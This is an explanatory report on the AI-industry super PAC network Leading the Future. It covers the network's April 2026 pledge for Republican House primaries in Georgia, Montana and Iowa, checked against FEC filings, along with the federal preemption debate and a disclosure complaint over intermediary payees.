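# Leading the Future's $1.5 million for Republican House candidates in Georgia, Montana and Iowa in 2026

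## Super PACs, AI regulation and the groups involved

Leading the Future is a network of American political committees that favours light national rules on artificial intelligence and opposes rules that differ from state to state. Nearly all its known money comes from AI executives and investors. In April 2026 it pledged to spend $1.5 million on three Republicans running for open seats in the House of Representatives, meaning seats whose current holders were not running again, in Georgia, Montana and Iowa.

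### What a super PAC may do

SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) defines a super PAC as a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, but cannot give them money or coordinate with their campaigns. It instead makes independent expenditures, usually on advertising, that openly support or oppose a candidate without any campaign's involvement. Federal court rulings in 2010 allowed this kind of spending. Leading the Future took $12.5 million from one person, while the most an individual could give a House candidate in 2026 was $3,500 per election.

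The Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes reports of this money. A group that makes an independent expenditure above a fairly low threshold must report it to the FEC within two days, or within one day close to an election, and must name the candidate, the amount, the payee and the purpose. Anyone can use these 24/48-hour reports to compare a pledge with the spending that followed, although the payee may be an intermediary company that passes the money on.

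Nonprofit advocacy groups work under looser rules. The Washington news outlet NOTUS explained in January 2026 that if their advertisements avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", these groups can praise or attack a named candidate and report only their total income, once a year, to the IRS. They do not have to name their donors. Both sides of the AI dispute pair super PACs with such a nonprofit, so the FEC's records cover only part of either side's money.

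### Why open primaries in safe seats

Each party usually chooses its House nominee in a spring or summer primary, and the nominees face each other in the November general election. In Georgia, the top two candidates go to a runoff if nobody wins a majority. In a safe seat, one party expects to win in November with almost any nominee, so its primary effectively chooses the member.

Far fewer people vote in a primary than in a general election, so the same budget allows more spending per voter. In a hypothetical but realistic district with 60,000 primary voters and 350,000 general election voters, $500,000 would come to more than $8 per voter in the primary and less than $1.50 in the general election. Primary voters also can't use party labels to choose between candidates, and when no incumbent is running, most of the candidates may be unknown outside their own town or profession. A few weeks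 of advertising can supply much of what voters know about them.

Members from safe districts seldom lose, so a newcomer who wins one primary may vote on AI bills for a decade or more. For a donor who cares about one policy and not much about which party holds the House, funding that primary is a better use of money than contributing to an expensive November contest.

Backing a candidate in a safe seat is still a gamble. The winner has no enforceable obligation to the donor, and a super PAC that supports the front-runner may be spending money on someone who would have won anyway. The party can also lose a seat that was forecast to be safe if the year is bad enough.

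### Leading the Future and its money

The network launched in August 2025 with a stated $100 million in backing. SiliconANGLE listed its backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Two political strategists, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, run it. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm whose clients include more than half of the Republican leadership in Congress, according to the launch announcement, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (Albany CEO, 2025). Vlasto, a partner at Bamberger & Vlasto, has advised companies and national political leaders. The network began with New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and planned to go national in 2026.

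Leading the Future mostly raises money and passes it on. By early June 2026 it had reported no independent expenditures of its own, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Two affiliated super PACs do the election spending, Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. American Mission reported the spending in the Georgia, Montana and Iowa districts. The newsletter Citation Needed describes American Mission as working mainly for federal rules that would override stronger state protections. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, pays for issue advertising. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it planned to spend eight figures on advertising between October 2025 and spring 2026.

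The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in hand at the start of 2026, NOTUS reported. Those totals cover the whole network, including its nonprofits. The year-end FEC filing for the super PAC at its centre, Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), shows $50.3 million received and $39.3 million in hand. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million of the receipts, which the filing attributes equally to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest.

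Lonsdale is not on that list, although the network names him among its main donors. His company, Lonsdale Enterprises, gave $250,000 directly to American Mission, and Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big. Those two gifts bring the total the three super PACs had raised from outside the network by the end of 2025 to about $51 million. The remaining $74 million or so of the $125 million does not appear in their filings.

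Some of that may have gone to nonprofits, which do not disclose their donors. But the figures fit better if the $125 million also included commitments that donors had not yet paid. If all of it had arrived, the network would have had to spend $55 million by New Year to have $70 million left, and the super PACs' filings account for less than $1.5 million of that spending. The running total also grew less than expected. Leading the Future received another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, which should have brought the total to $150 million. But the network announced a total of "more than $140 million" in April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The April figure may have been loosely rounded, but more likely the January figure already included part of the new money.

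NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave $5 million each to Think Big, American Mission and the nonprofit Build American AI in 2025. But the filing shows that it paid out only $11 million in total, including $10 million to other committees, so $5 million for Build American AI cannot have come from that account by the end of the year.

Leading the Future, American Mission's parent, sent it $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February 2026, several times the $1.5 million it was about to pledge to the three House candidates. Leading the Future still held $51 million at the end of March. Three months later, after giving each affiliate another $10 million, it had $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

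### One national law or fifty state ones

Moffatt and Vlasto say they choose candidates by their commitment to a "national regulatory framework on AI". In practice, that means federal preemption, in which a single law from Congress overrides some or all state AI laws. California has passed several bills on AI development, and other states have followed or are considering doing so.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress from March, makes the fullest official argument for preemption. It treats AI development as "inherently interstate". A company trains one model and offers it everywhere, so a rule made in California also affects what people use in Iowa, and fifty different rules would burden every developer, including small ones. The White House adds that AI development bears on foreign policy and national security,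 which are federal responsibilities, and Moffatt and Vlasto make a similar point about the race with China. Under this plan, states could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children and consumers, decide where data centres go, and set terms for their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development itself or penalise a developer when somebody else breaks the law with its model.

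Opponents answer that this would remove existing protections and replace them with little. The same recommendations include a "minimally burdensome" standard and advise Congress against creating a new body to regulate AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called them "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In April 2026 a coalition of advocacy organisations wrote to a group of Democrats urging them to refuse Leading the Future's support, citing rising costs, harm to children, threatened jobs, deepfakes and the power of a few technology companies. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws, told NOTUS that the network's backers want "unbridled control" over work, schools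 and utility bills.

The two sides are closer on principle than this language suggests, since someone can want a national law and also want it to be strict. They disagree about whether that law should override stricter state laws. A federal ceiling would override them, giving the industry uniform rules at whatever level Congress can agree on. If the federal law were only a floor, stricter state laws would remain, along with much of the variation the industry objects to. The opponents have the stronger argument on the White House text, which plainly sets a low ceiling. Their case would be much weaker against a ceiling that came with demanding federal duties.

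EPIC's director, Alan Butler, also argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can cancel state laws. If he is right, the industry needs an act of Congress to preempt them, which gives it a reason to spend money on House races.

### Where preemption stood in April and December 2026

When Leading the Future made its pledge in April, no such act existed. Congress had failed at least twice to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. NOTUS attributed the failures to opposition in both parties. President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. The White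 House released its recommendations on 20 March. Republican leaders promised to work with Democrats on them, but a lack of consensus could doom the effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, is fairly narrow. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would not affect general law, protections for minors or rules for those who deploy or use AI. A Senate draft in September went further on both preemption and federal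 regulation. It would override state laws, put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. By then, Colorado had replaced its act with a milder law based on notices, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the original.

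As of December 2026, there is still no federal AI statute. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the FRONTIER Act would stand. This would create a national framework, but hardly the one Leading the Future wanted. Any such bill would also have to get past a president who prefers a light touch and could veto it. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thinks the veto threat creates an opening for a modest compromise. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith, Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, though a federal standard could still come.

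### The groups on the other side

Leading the Future's main opponent, Public First, has much the same structure. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, helped found it to back candidates of both parties who support AI regulation. Its central organisation is a nonprofit, Public First Action, whose only disclosed donor, the AI company Anthropic, gave it $20 million in early 2026. Three super PACs are tied to it: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Donors to Public First PAC included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and employees of OpenAI, whose president helps fund Leading the Future.

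Guardrails Alliance is a newer and much smaller super PAC, founded by Democratic organisers and supported by tech workers. It campaigns for strong safety rules and workers' rights, and against what it regards as an attempt by AI billionaires to buy elections. According to a spending map under its name, Leading the Future's money comes "almost entirely from a handful of Silicon Valley billionaires". In 2025, the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz gave all but $100,000 of the $50.1 million contributed to Leading the Future's central super PAC.

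The two sides clashed directly over Bores's run for Congress in New York. By May 2026, according to the same map, AI-focused groups had spent $4.2 million supporting Bores and $2.9 million opposing him. He then lost the Democratic primary. The safety side had the larger budget in that race, but Axios judged it far behind in overall fundraising. Super PAC balances support that judgment. At the end of June, the Public First committees and Guardrails Alliance held about $2.5 million combined, while Leading the Future held $31.5 million. The gap may be much narrower with the nonprofits included, since Carson said in April that Public First Action had more than $50 million on hand, about as much as Leading the Future's own account held at the time.

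## What Leading the Future announced on 6 April 2026

In the Fox News exclusive *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, Pack and Steinhauser (2026) reported on 6 April that Leading the Future would spend $1.5 million supporting Jim Kingston in Georgia's 1st District, Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st and Chris McGowan in Iowa's 4th. The money would pay for broadcast, cable and digital advertising and direct mail.

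Pack and Steinhauser did not say how the network would divide the sum among the candidates, and its later FEC filings show a very uneven split. An equal split would have given each candidate $500,000, roughly what the network had spent on each of two winning House candidates a month earlier. Because the network announced only a total, readers can use the filings to check whether it spent that total, but not whether any one candidate received the planned share.

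President Trump had already endorsed Flint and McGowan. He had not yet endorsed anyone in Georgia's 1st District, where Kingston was seeking the seat that Representative Buddy Carter was giving up to run for the Senate. A Trump endorsement is a large advantage in a Republican primary, so the network's money could make more of a difference in Kingston's race than in the other two.

### The stated reason

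Zac Moffatt, the network's co-strategist, told Fox, "Our recent success across other primaries has allowed us to expand our footprint." He described the candidates as "pro-innovation" and said they understood the need for a national regulatory framework on AI. He did not explain why the network had picked these three, and Pack and Steinhauser did not describe the candidates' views on AI.

Moffatt's reason is a little odd if taken literally, because winning a primary does not add money to a super PAC's account, and Leading the Future could easily have afforded $1.5 million however its earlier candidates had done. But a winning record can make the network's support look valuable and its opposition look dangerous. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that politicians would probably listen to an industry that spends heavily on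 elections and might be afraid to cross it.

Pack and Steinhauser also repeated the network's claim to have raised more than $125 million in 2025. Two months earlier, Fox News (2026) had described the same figure as $125 million "in commitments", which suggests that donors may not have paid all of it yet.

### Three claims to test

Pack and Steinhauser claimed that the districts were "reliably Republican", that all three candidates faced primary challengers, and that an outside group's money "could prove decisive". This report checks each claim in its accounts of the individual races.

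The first claim is a forecast about November. The second is about who was on the ballot, and it was wrong in Iowa, where McGowan won the primary unopposed. The third is much harder to check, since "could" is compatible with almost any result, but it depends on the second because money can only decide a primary with at least two candidates.

### The primaries of March 2026

Pack and Steinhauser said the pledge followed "a string of primary wins" in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. North Carolina and Texas voted on 3 March and Illinois on 17 March. The table covers the six candidates they named as successes and one they left out, Jesse Jackson Jr. The sums for Republicans are Transformer's totals from FEC filings, and those for Democrats come from press reports.

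| Candidate | District | Spent in support | Position on 6 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | $509,067 | Won |
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas 10th | $747,550 | Won |
| Jessica Steinmann (R) | Texas 8th | $511,025 | Won |
| Jace Yarbrough (R) | Texas 32nd | $129,367 | Nominee, after the runner-up withdrew |
| Tom Sell (R) | Texas 19th | $578,986 | In a runoff |
| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois 8th | About $1.1 million | Won |
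| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois 2nd | More than $1 million | Lost |

Buckhout, a retired Army colonel, was the network's first major investment of the campaign. Pack and Steinhauser credited its advertising with her win over a crowded field, but gave no polling or other evidence. Buckhout also had the advantage of having been the Republican nominee in 2024, when she nearly beat the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, who won with 49.5% of the vote. Still, she won the five-way primary by only five points, so half a million dollars of advertising may well have mattered.

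A Democrat held the seat, and NOTUS's *Laurie Buckhout Will Face Rep. Don Davis* called the district the most competitive in the state. Redistricting had made it friendlier to Republicans. Trump carried the old district with about 51% of the vote in 2024, and WHQR (2026) reported that a Republican would have won more than 55% within the new lines. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) counted it among three "red seats" that all but guaranteed the network new allies in Congress.

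In Texas, Gober and Steinmann each won a majority on 3 March and avoided a runoff. American Mission, the network's Republican affiliate, spent almost $1.26 million on the two candidates. The Texas Tribune, citing the tracking firm AdImpact, reported that American Mission paid for nearly half of all advertising on Gober's behalf.

The Yarbrough and Sell races are weaker evidence of the network's influence. Pack and Steinhauser wrote that Leading the Future had spent $1.4 million on four Texans who "all won or advanced to the runoff". All four did, but the $1.4 million matches its spending on only three of them. Gober, Steinmann and Yarbrough account for $1.39 million, and adding Sell brings the total to $1.97 million.

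More importantly, Sell reached the runoff without the network's help, taking 40% in the first round, more than double any opponent's share. The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission had stayed out of the race until then. Transformer's records date American Mission's two payments to 9 and 11 March.

The same is probably true of Yarbrough, who won 49%, just short of a majority. Transformer lists American Mission's spending on Yarbrough under the runoff, not the first round, and Axios did not count him among the network's successes two days after the vote. His opponent, Ryan Binkley, won 22%. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Binkley withdrew on 17 March, so there was no runoff and Yarbrough was already the nominee when Fox published the pledge. Sell won his runoff in May, and all four Texans won their seats in November.

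The network did less well in Illinois. Its Democratic affiliate, Think Big, backed two former members of Congress, Bean and Jackson, who were trying to return in districts where the Democratic nominee was almost certain to win in November. Bean won with 32% against 27% for the tech entrepreneur Junaid Ahmed, and six other candidates shared the rest, according to Inside Elections' *Illinois Primary Results*.

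Pack and Steinhauser credited the network with helping Bean defeat "several far-left opponents". It did help, but Think Big's $1.1 million was only about a fifth of the combined spending by three outside groups. Elect Chicago Women, which reportedly has ties to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, spent $4 million, and a cryptocurrency super PAC spent $557,000, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. In a five-point race, outside money as a whole could easily have made the difference, but there is no good way to isolate Think Big's contribution.

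Jackson lost the 2nd District to Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner, by 40% to 29%. He had served time in prison after pleading guilty in a fraud case in 2013, which gave opponents an obvious line of attack. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reported about $1 million in spending against him by Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic super PAC tied to Public First, while a group linked to AIPAC spent millions for Miller. This was the only March primary in which both AI networks spent heavily on the same candidate, with Leading the Future supporting Jackson and Public First's network opposing him.

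Brown's article said AI and cryptocurrency money had "mostly lost" in Illinois. That is fair for the two industries together, largely because cryptocurrency groups spent more than $10 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Senate nomination, and failed. Roll Call's *Big spenders have mixed night in Illinois* (2026) called the results mixed, which fits Leading the Future better because it won one race and lost one.

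### What the voters saw

The March advertising seldom mentioned AI. American Mission's television advertisement for Gober called him a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was his support for investing in Texas technology to "defeat China". Steinmann's advertisement promised that she would advance American innovation, support the police and make life more affordable. Brown found that in Illinois the AI and cryptocurrency groups mostly promised that their candidates would fight the Trump administration and support liberal policies.

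So the network's affiliates were promoting Trump's allies in one state and his opponents in another. That makes sense for donors who want both parties' votes on one issue. But the primary results did not test public support for a national AI framework, because most of the advertising did not mention one. A likely reason, according to the Texas Tribune, is that most voters polled were sceptical of AI and did not want data centres near their homes.

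### The network's record with Jackson included

By 6 April, six of the seven candidates in the table had a final primary result, and five of those six (83%) were nominees, whereas Pack and Steinhauser's list implied that all had won. Fox already knew about Jackson, because its February report had named him and Bean among the network's next investments.

Including Yarbrough makes the record look slightly better than it should, because his last opponent withdrew. Of the five candidates the network had clearly backed before their decisive vote, Buckhout, Gober, Steinmann and Bean won and Jackson lost. The success rate is lower when measured in dollars, because more than a quarter of the roughly $3.9 million spent on those five went to Jackson. With so few races, one different result would change any of these rates substantially.

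By the end of March, American Mission had also reported spending $686,580 to support Clay Fuller in Georgia's 14th District, a race that was still undecided at the time of the announcement and that Fuller later won. Pack and Steinhauser did not mention this spending, although it was in the same state as Kingston's race and exceeded what each candidate's share would be if the new pledge were divided equally.

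The bigger problem with the record is how the network chose its candidates. Veronica Irwin argued in Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* that Leading the Future was "claiming sure-fire winners as its own". Irwin's main examples were Gober and Steinmann, both endorsed by Trump. Irwin reasoned that because Texas requires a majority, their outright wins showed that neither race had ever been close.

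A majority on election day does not prove that the candidate would have had one without the advertising, because the final vote includes whatever the advertising added. Trump's endorsements are better evidence that the two candidates were already strong, and Sell's case is better still, since the network spent its money after seeing the first-round result. Irwin's general point holds up well. A group that picks front-runners will usually win, whether or not its spending works.

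Irwin contrasted this with Public First, whose three Texas candidates all went to runoffs. In North Carolina, its Democratic affiliate spent $1.62 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who led by just over 1,000 votes when Axios reported on the primary. Irwin thought the group was spending where it might change a result, even if that meant giving up an easy victory to announce.

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, two were still awaiting theirs, and only Jackson had lost, according to a CNBC report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only one, Alex Bores's in New York. If a group that chose closer races did almost as well, a high win rate is weak evidence of how much either network's money achieved.

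Picking likely winners can still be a sensible strategy for a donor who wants allies in Congress, because a candidate who wins easily is as useful an ally as one who wins narrowly. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups were trying to elect "kindred spirits" who already agreed with them, not to change anyone's mind. Roberts added that the new members' influence would depend on which party controlled the House and which committees they joined.

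The March primaries were better evidence that the network would spend what it announced. In February it had told Fox it would put half a million dollars behind Buckhout and seven figures into the Illinois races. It then spent $509,067 on Buckhout and more than $1 million on each of the two Illinois Democrats. That record left little reason in April to doubt that it would spend the $1.5 million.

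## What was spent, and how it was paid

American Mission, Leading the Future's affiliate for Republican races, reported spending about $1.59 million supporting Kingston, Flint and McGowan, slightly more than the $1.5 million in the Fox News announcement. Three-fifths of the money went to Kingston's race and almost none to McGowan's.

| Candidate | District | When | Spent in support | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
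| Jim Kingston | Georgia 1st | April | $960,428 | 61% |
| Aaron Flint | Montana 1st | April and May | $590,428 | 37% |
| Chris McGowan | Iowa 4th | Date not given | $34,665 | 2% |
| All three | | | $1,585,521 | 100% |
| Pledge of 6 April | | | $1,500,000 | |

The network spent $1,550,856 to support Kingston and Flint alone, so it kept its promise even if the small Iowa figure is wrong. All the spending with a known date came before the primaries.

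Transformer's tracker pages for the three races total $1,424,017, which is 5% less than $1.5 million. The total is low only because Transformer counted American Mission's first payment in Montana and missed the later ones.

### Georgia and Iowa

On 17 April, 11 days after the pledge and a month before Georgia's primary, American Mission paid $951,928 for "media placement", or advertising time and space. It paid another $8,500 for media production on 20 April. Both payments appear in an appendix to *Complaint* (2026), which Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance watchdog, filed with the FEC against American Mission and Think Big.

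The appendix does not name candidates, but the two payments were almost certainly for Kingston. They add up to exactly the total in Transformer's *GA House District 01 Primary*. American Mission had already backed six other Republicans: Buckhout, the four Texans and Clay Fuller. Transformer's totals for those six and Kingston add up to $4,123,003, which matches to the dollar the complaint's figure for all of American Mission's independent expenditures up to that point. Kingston's share was almost a quarter, more than any of the other six had received in support.

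Kingston's total had not changed by July, according to Citation Needed. Its tracker lists $1,908,562 in total spending by American Mission in Georgia. Subtracting the spending on Kingston and Fuller leaves about $262,000, which matches what American Mission spent on a candidate named Gaines in the 10th District.

American Mission paid $250,000 for media placement and text messages in Georgia on 31 March, and the advertising reached the public on 2 April. It reported the spending on 3 April, three days before the pledge. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists the candidate as Fuller, in the special election in the 14th District, so the money was not part of the Kingston campaign or the other two races.

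Leading the Future had pledged $500,000 for Fuller in March, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker with a dated log of filings. This payment brought American Mission's spending on Fuller to more than a third above that pledge, a much wider margin than for the April pledge.

The Iowa figure is the least certain. Transformer's *Iowa* lists $34,665 in support of McGowan, without a date or purpose. The log in *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, which runs to 22 June, includes no filing for McGowan. The sum is about what American Mission paid for one round of mail in Montana. Transformer's Iowa total may be out of date, as its Montana total was, but American Mission would have had to spend 14 times that amount to give McGowan an equal third of the pledge.

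### Three different totals for Flint

Published totals for Flint range from $428,924 to about $877,000. Citation Needed's total of $590,428 is the best supported because it matches a series of individual filings.

The lowest total, in Transformer's *MT House District 01 Primary*, covers only American Mission's first payment, dated 23 April in the log. The page also lists Flint as the winner of the 2 June primary, so Transformer evidently updated the result but not the spending total.

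The log then lists mailings of about $36,000 on 8 May, $36,000 on 11 May and $54,000 on 18 May, which brought the total to $555,000. By 25 May, about $35,000 more had raised it to $590,000. The tracker's total for Flint jumped to $877,000 that day, with no explanation.

Double counting doesn't fit the numbers here, though it often inflates totals like this one. Counting the April payment twice would have taken Flint's total past $1 million, and counting all the later money twice would have taken it to only about $752,000. A super PAC reports the same expenditure first in a 24/48-hour report and later in its regular monthly or quarterly report, so a tracker that adds the two together counts the money twice. Candidate pages such as the FEC's *Flint, Aaron* avoid this by leaving the 24/48-hour reports out of their outside-spending totals.

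General election spending doesn't explain the jump either, because the jump came eight days before the primary. In October, Citation Needed still gave $590,428 as the total for both elections. That sum and the $412,500 that Guardrails Alliance spent against Flint make up the whole $1 million that Citation Needed counted from PACs in the district. A further $287,000 from American Mission would exceed that count.

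The tracker probably credited Flint with money for another Montana Republican. On 19 June its log added $286,000 from American Mission for Kurt Alme, a Senate candidate in Montana, and noted that his race was separate from Flint's. That is almost exactly the size of the unexplained jump, though the match could be a coincidence. The 25 May entry contains at least one other mistake, since it puts California's primary in March, while an entry from six days earlier gives the date as 2 June.

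American Mission might also have reported more spending on Flint and then corrected the report. Super PACs sometimes make large corrections. Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported spending $1 million against Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, and in March it amended that figure to zero, according to the same log. The amendment casts doubt on Brown's account of the race, which counted the $1 million.

Whichever explanation is right, the network met its pledge. If the $877,000 figure is correct, it spent about $1.87 million in the three races, a quarter more than it had announced.

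### Summit Ridge Media Group

American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, a company registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, for the Kingston campaign. American Mission did not report paying a television station, a printer or an advertising agency for the campaign. Summit Ridge's address is a mailbox at the Ridgeview Mail Center in Reno, Nevada. The Campaign Legal Center could find no website for the company, and no other trace of it online beyond campaign finance records and its registration.

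Summit Ridge was the only payee for American Mission's independent expenditures up to the end of April. It was still the payee in June, when American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed two payments to it, totalling $220,617, in support of the Oklahoma Senate candidate Kevin Hern. Summit Ridge therefore very likely handled the Montana and Iowa money as well.

The filings show how much American Mission spent on Kingston and when, but not who made the advertisements, where they ran or how much Summit Ridge kept. Some of this can be found in the political advertising orders that television stations have to publish, which often name the agency that placed them. No equivalent federal rule covers mail or text messages.

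The missing names also make it harder to enforce the ban on coordination. A super PAC and a campaign that hire the same consultant could share plans through that person, which FEC rules are meant to prevent. Outsiders can't check for shared consultants if the super PAC's filings name only an intermediary. The Campaign Legal Center makes this point in general terms and does not allege that American Mission coordinated with Kingston, Flint or McGowan.

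### The Campaign Legal Center's complaint

The Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint on 5 May 2026, two weeks before Georgia's primary. It alleges that two super PACs, American Mission and Think Big, have illegally hidden the final recipients of more than $10.5 million. The complaint also names their treasurers, including Think Big's Josh Vlasto, one of the two strategists who run Leading the Future.

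Federal law requires a political committee to report the name and address of everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, along with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. The dispute is about whether reporting only the company the committee pays directly is enough. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to list the suppliers its media firm used. The firm was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it, the two had negotiated their contract at arm's length, and the firm expected to have other clients.

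Later cases limited this exception. The FEC found probable cause to believe that Steve Stockman's campaign had broken the law by not listing payments it made through a vendor. A campaign official had started the vendor, which worked mostly for the campaign and operated from the campaign's headquarters. The FEC also acted against campaigns that used a vendor to hide a particular recipient. Woody Jenkins's Senate campaign had concealed its use of a phone bank company connected to the white supremacist David Duke, and Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign had concealed payments to an Iowa state senator who supported her.

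The Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern Production Consultants LLC, its counterpart at Think Big, do not qualify for the 1983 exception. Both companies registered in Delaware on the same day and use rented mailboxes in Nevada. American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $4.15 million, about 95% of the super PAC's total spending. Think Big had paid Lantern $6.5 million, or 97% of its total.

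Neither company appeared to have customers outside the network. Lantern's only known client was Think Big. Summit Ridge's only known clients were American Mission and a Florida state committee that Leading the Future funds entirely and that supported Byron Donalds for governor.

The range of services was also unusual for such new companies. American Mission paid Summit Ridge for television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting and website services, and Think Big paid Lantern for services including polling, research, direct mail and print advertising. American Mission also reported paying Summit Ridge $2,500 for a "bank fee". The Campaign Legal Center concludes from all this that the companies are "payment clearinghouses" that pass the money on to the real suppliers.

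Ten of the payments are a round sum plus $25, which supports that conclusion, though the complaint does not discuss it. Examples are $354,025 and $511,025 to Summit Ridge and $170,025 to Lantern. Think Big also reported a separate $25 payment to Lantern as a "payment processing fee". One would expect these amounts if the companies were passing on suppliers' invoices with a bank charge added. Neither of the Kingston payments has the extra $25.

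The evidence that the companies have no other clients is stronger than the evidence about who controls them. Nobody has shown publicly who owns or runs either company, whereas in the Stockman case the FEC could point to a named campaign official. A consultant could also have a legitimate reason to set up a separate company for one large client. But an investigation is the obvious way to find out who controls the companies, and opening one legally requires only "reason to believe" that a violation occurred, not proof.

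The Campaign Legal Center asks the FEC to make that finding and investigate immediately. It also wants an injunction against further violations and civil penalties large enough to deter them. It does not ask for any candidate to return money or lose a nomination, which would make little sense because the alleged duty to report the payments belongs to the super PACs.

### The network's reply and a regulator without a quorum

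Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

American Mission could make a serious legal argument in its defense. In 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about MAGA PAC, the committee that had run Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. They reasoned, among other things, that a committee has to name a supplier only when the company it pays is "merely a conduit" for an intended recipient. Under that reading, a vendor's dependence on one client would not be enough to require disclosure. The FEC would need evidence that American Mission had chosen the final recipients and used Summit Ridge only to pay them. The Campaign Legal Center calls this reading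 legally flawed, and litigation over the dismissal was still under way when it filed the new complaint.

Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, told The Intercept that the suppliers may not want their names in FEC reports. A consultant who also works for candidates critical of AI companies would have a commercial reason to stay anonymous, so this is plausible. But no direct evidence supports it, and a supplier's wish for privacy would not excuse a super PAC from a duty to report.

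The FEC has not been able to rule on any of this. By October it had only two members and could not enforce campaign finance law, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). It could still receive and publish reports, so the spending totals are available, but it could not act on complaints about what those reports left out.

The FEC may soon regain its quorum. On 1 December the Senate Rules Committee voted along party lines to advance two nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was expected to vote on the evening of 7 December (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

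Two new members would give the FEC four, the minimum for a quorum. Opening an investigation also takes four votes, so every member would have to agree. Given the 2022 vote on MAGA PAC, the complaint could easily fail even with a quorum.

The practice has continued on a larger scale. By late October, American Mission had paid $17.4 million through Summit Ridge and Think Big had paid $21.3 million through Lantern, according to Bot Mutiny. The two figures add up to $38.7 million, though The Intercept described the combined amount only as more than $30 million. The Campaign Legal Center had counted less than a third of that total in its complaint.

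### How little went to the general election

On 29 October, five days before the vote, The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated from FEC records and independent race ratings that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, had spent $50.7 million on primaries.

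The $21.3 million that the two networks spent supporting or opposing Alex Bores in his New York primary accounts for a large part of that. Without that race, the share going to contested general elections would still have been only about 8%.

Bot Mutiny reported that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October. Of this, $2.3 million (about 31%) went to competitive races, and all of that supported Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election, all of it in the previous few days.

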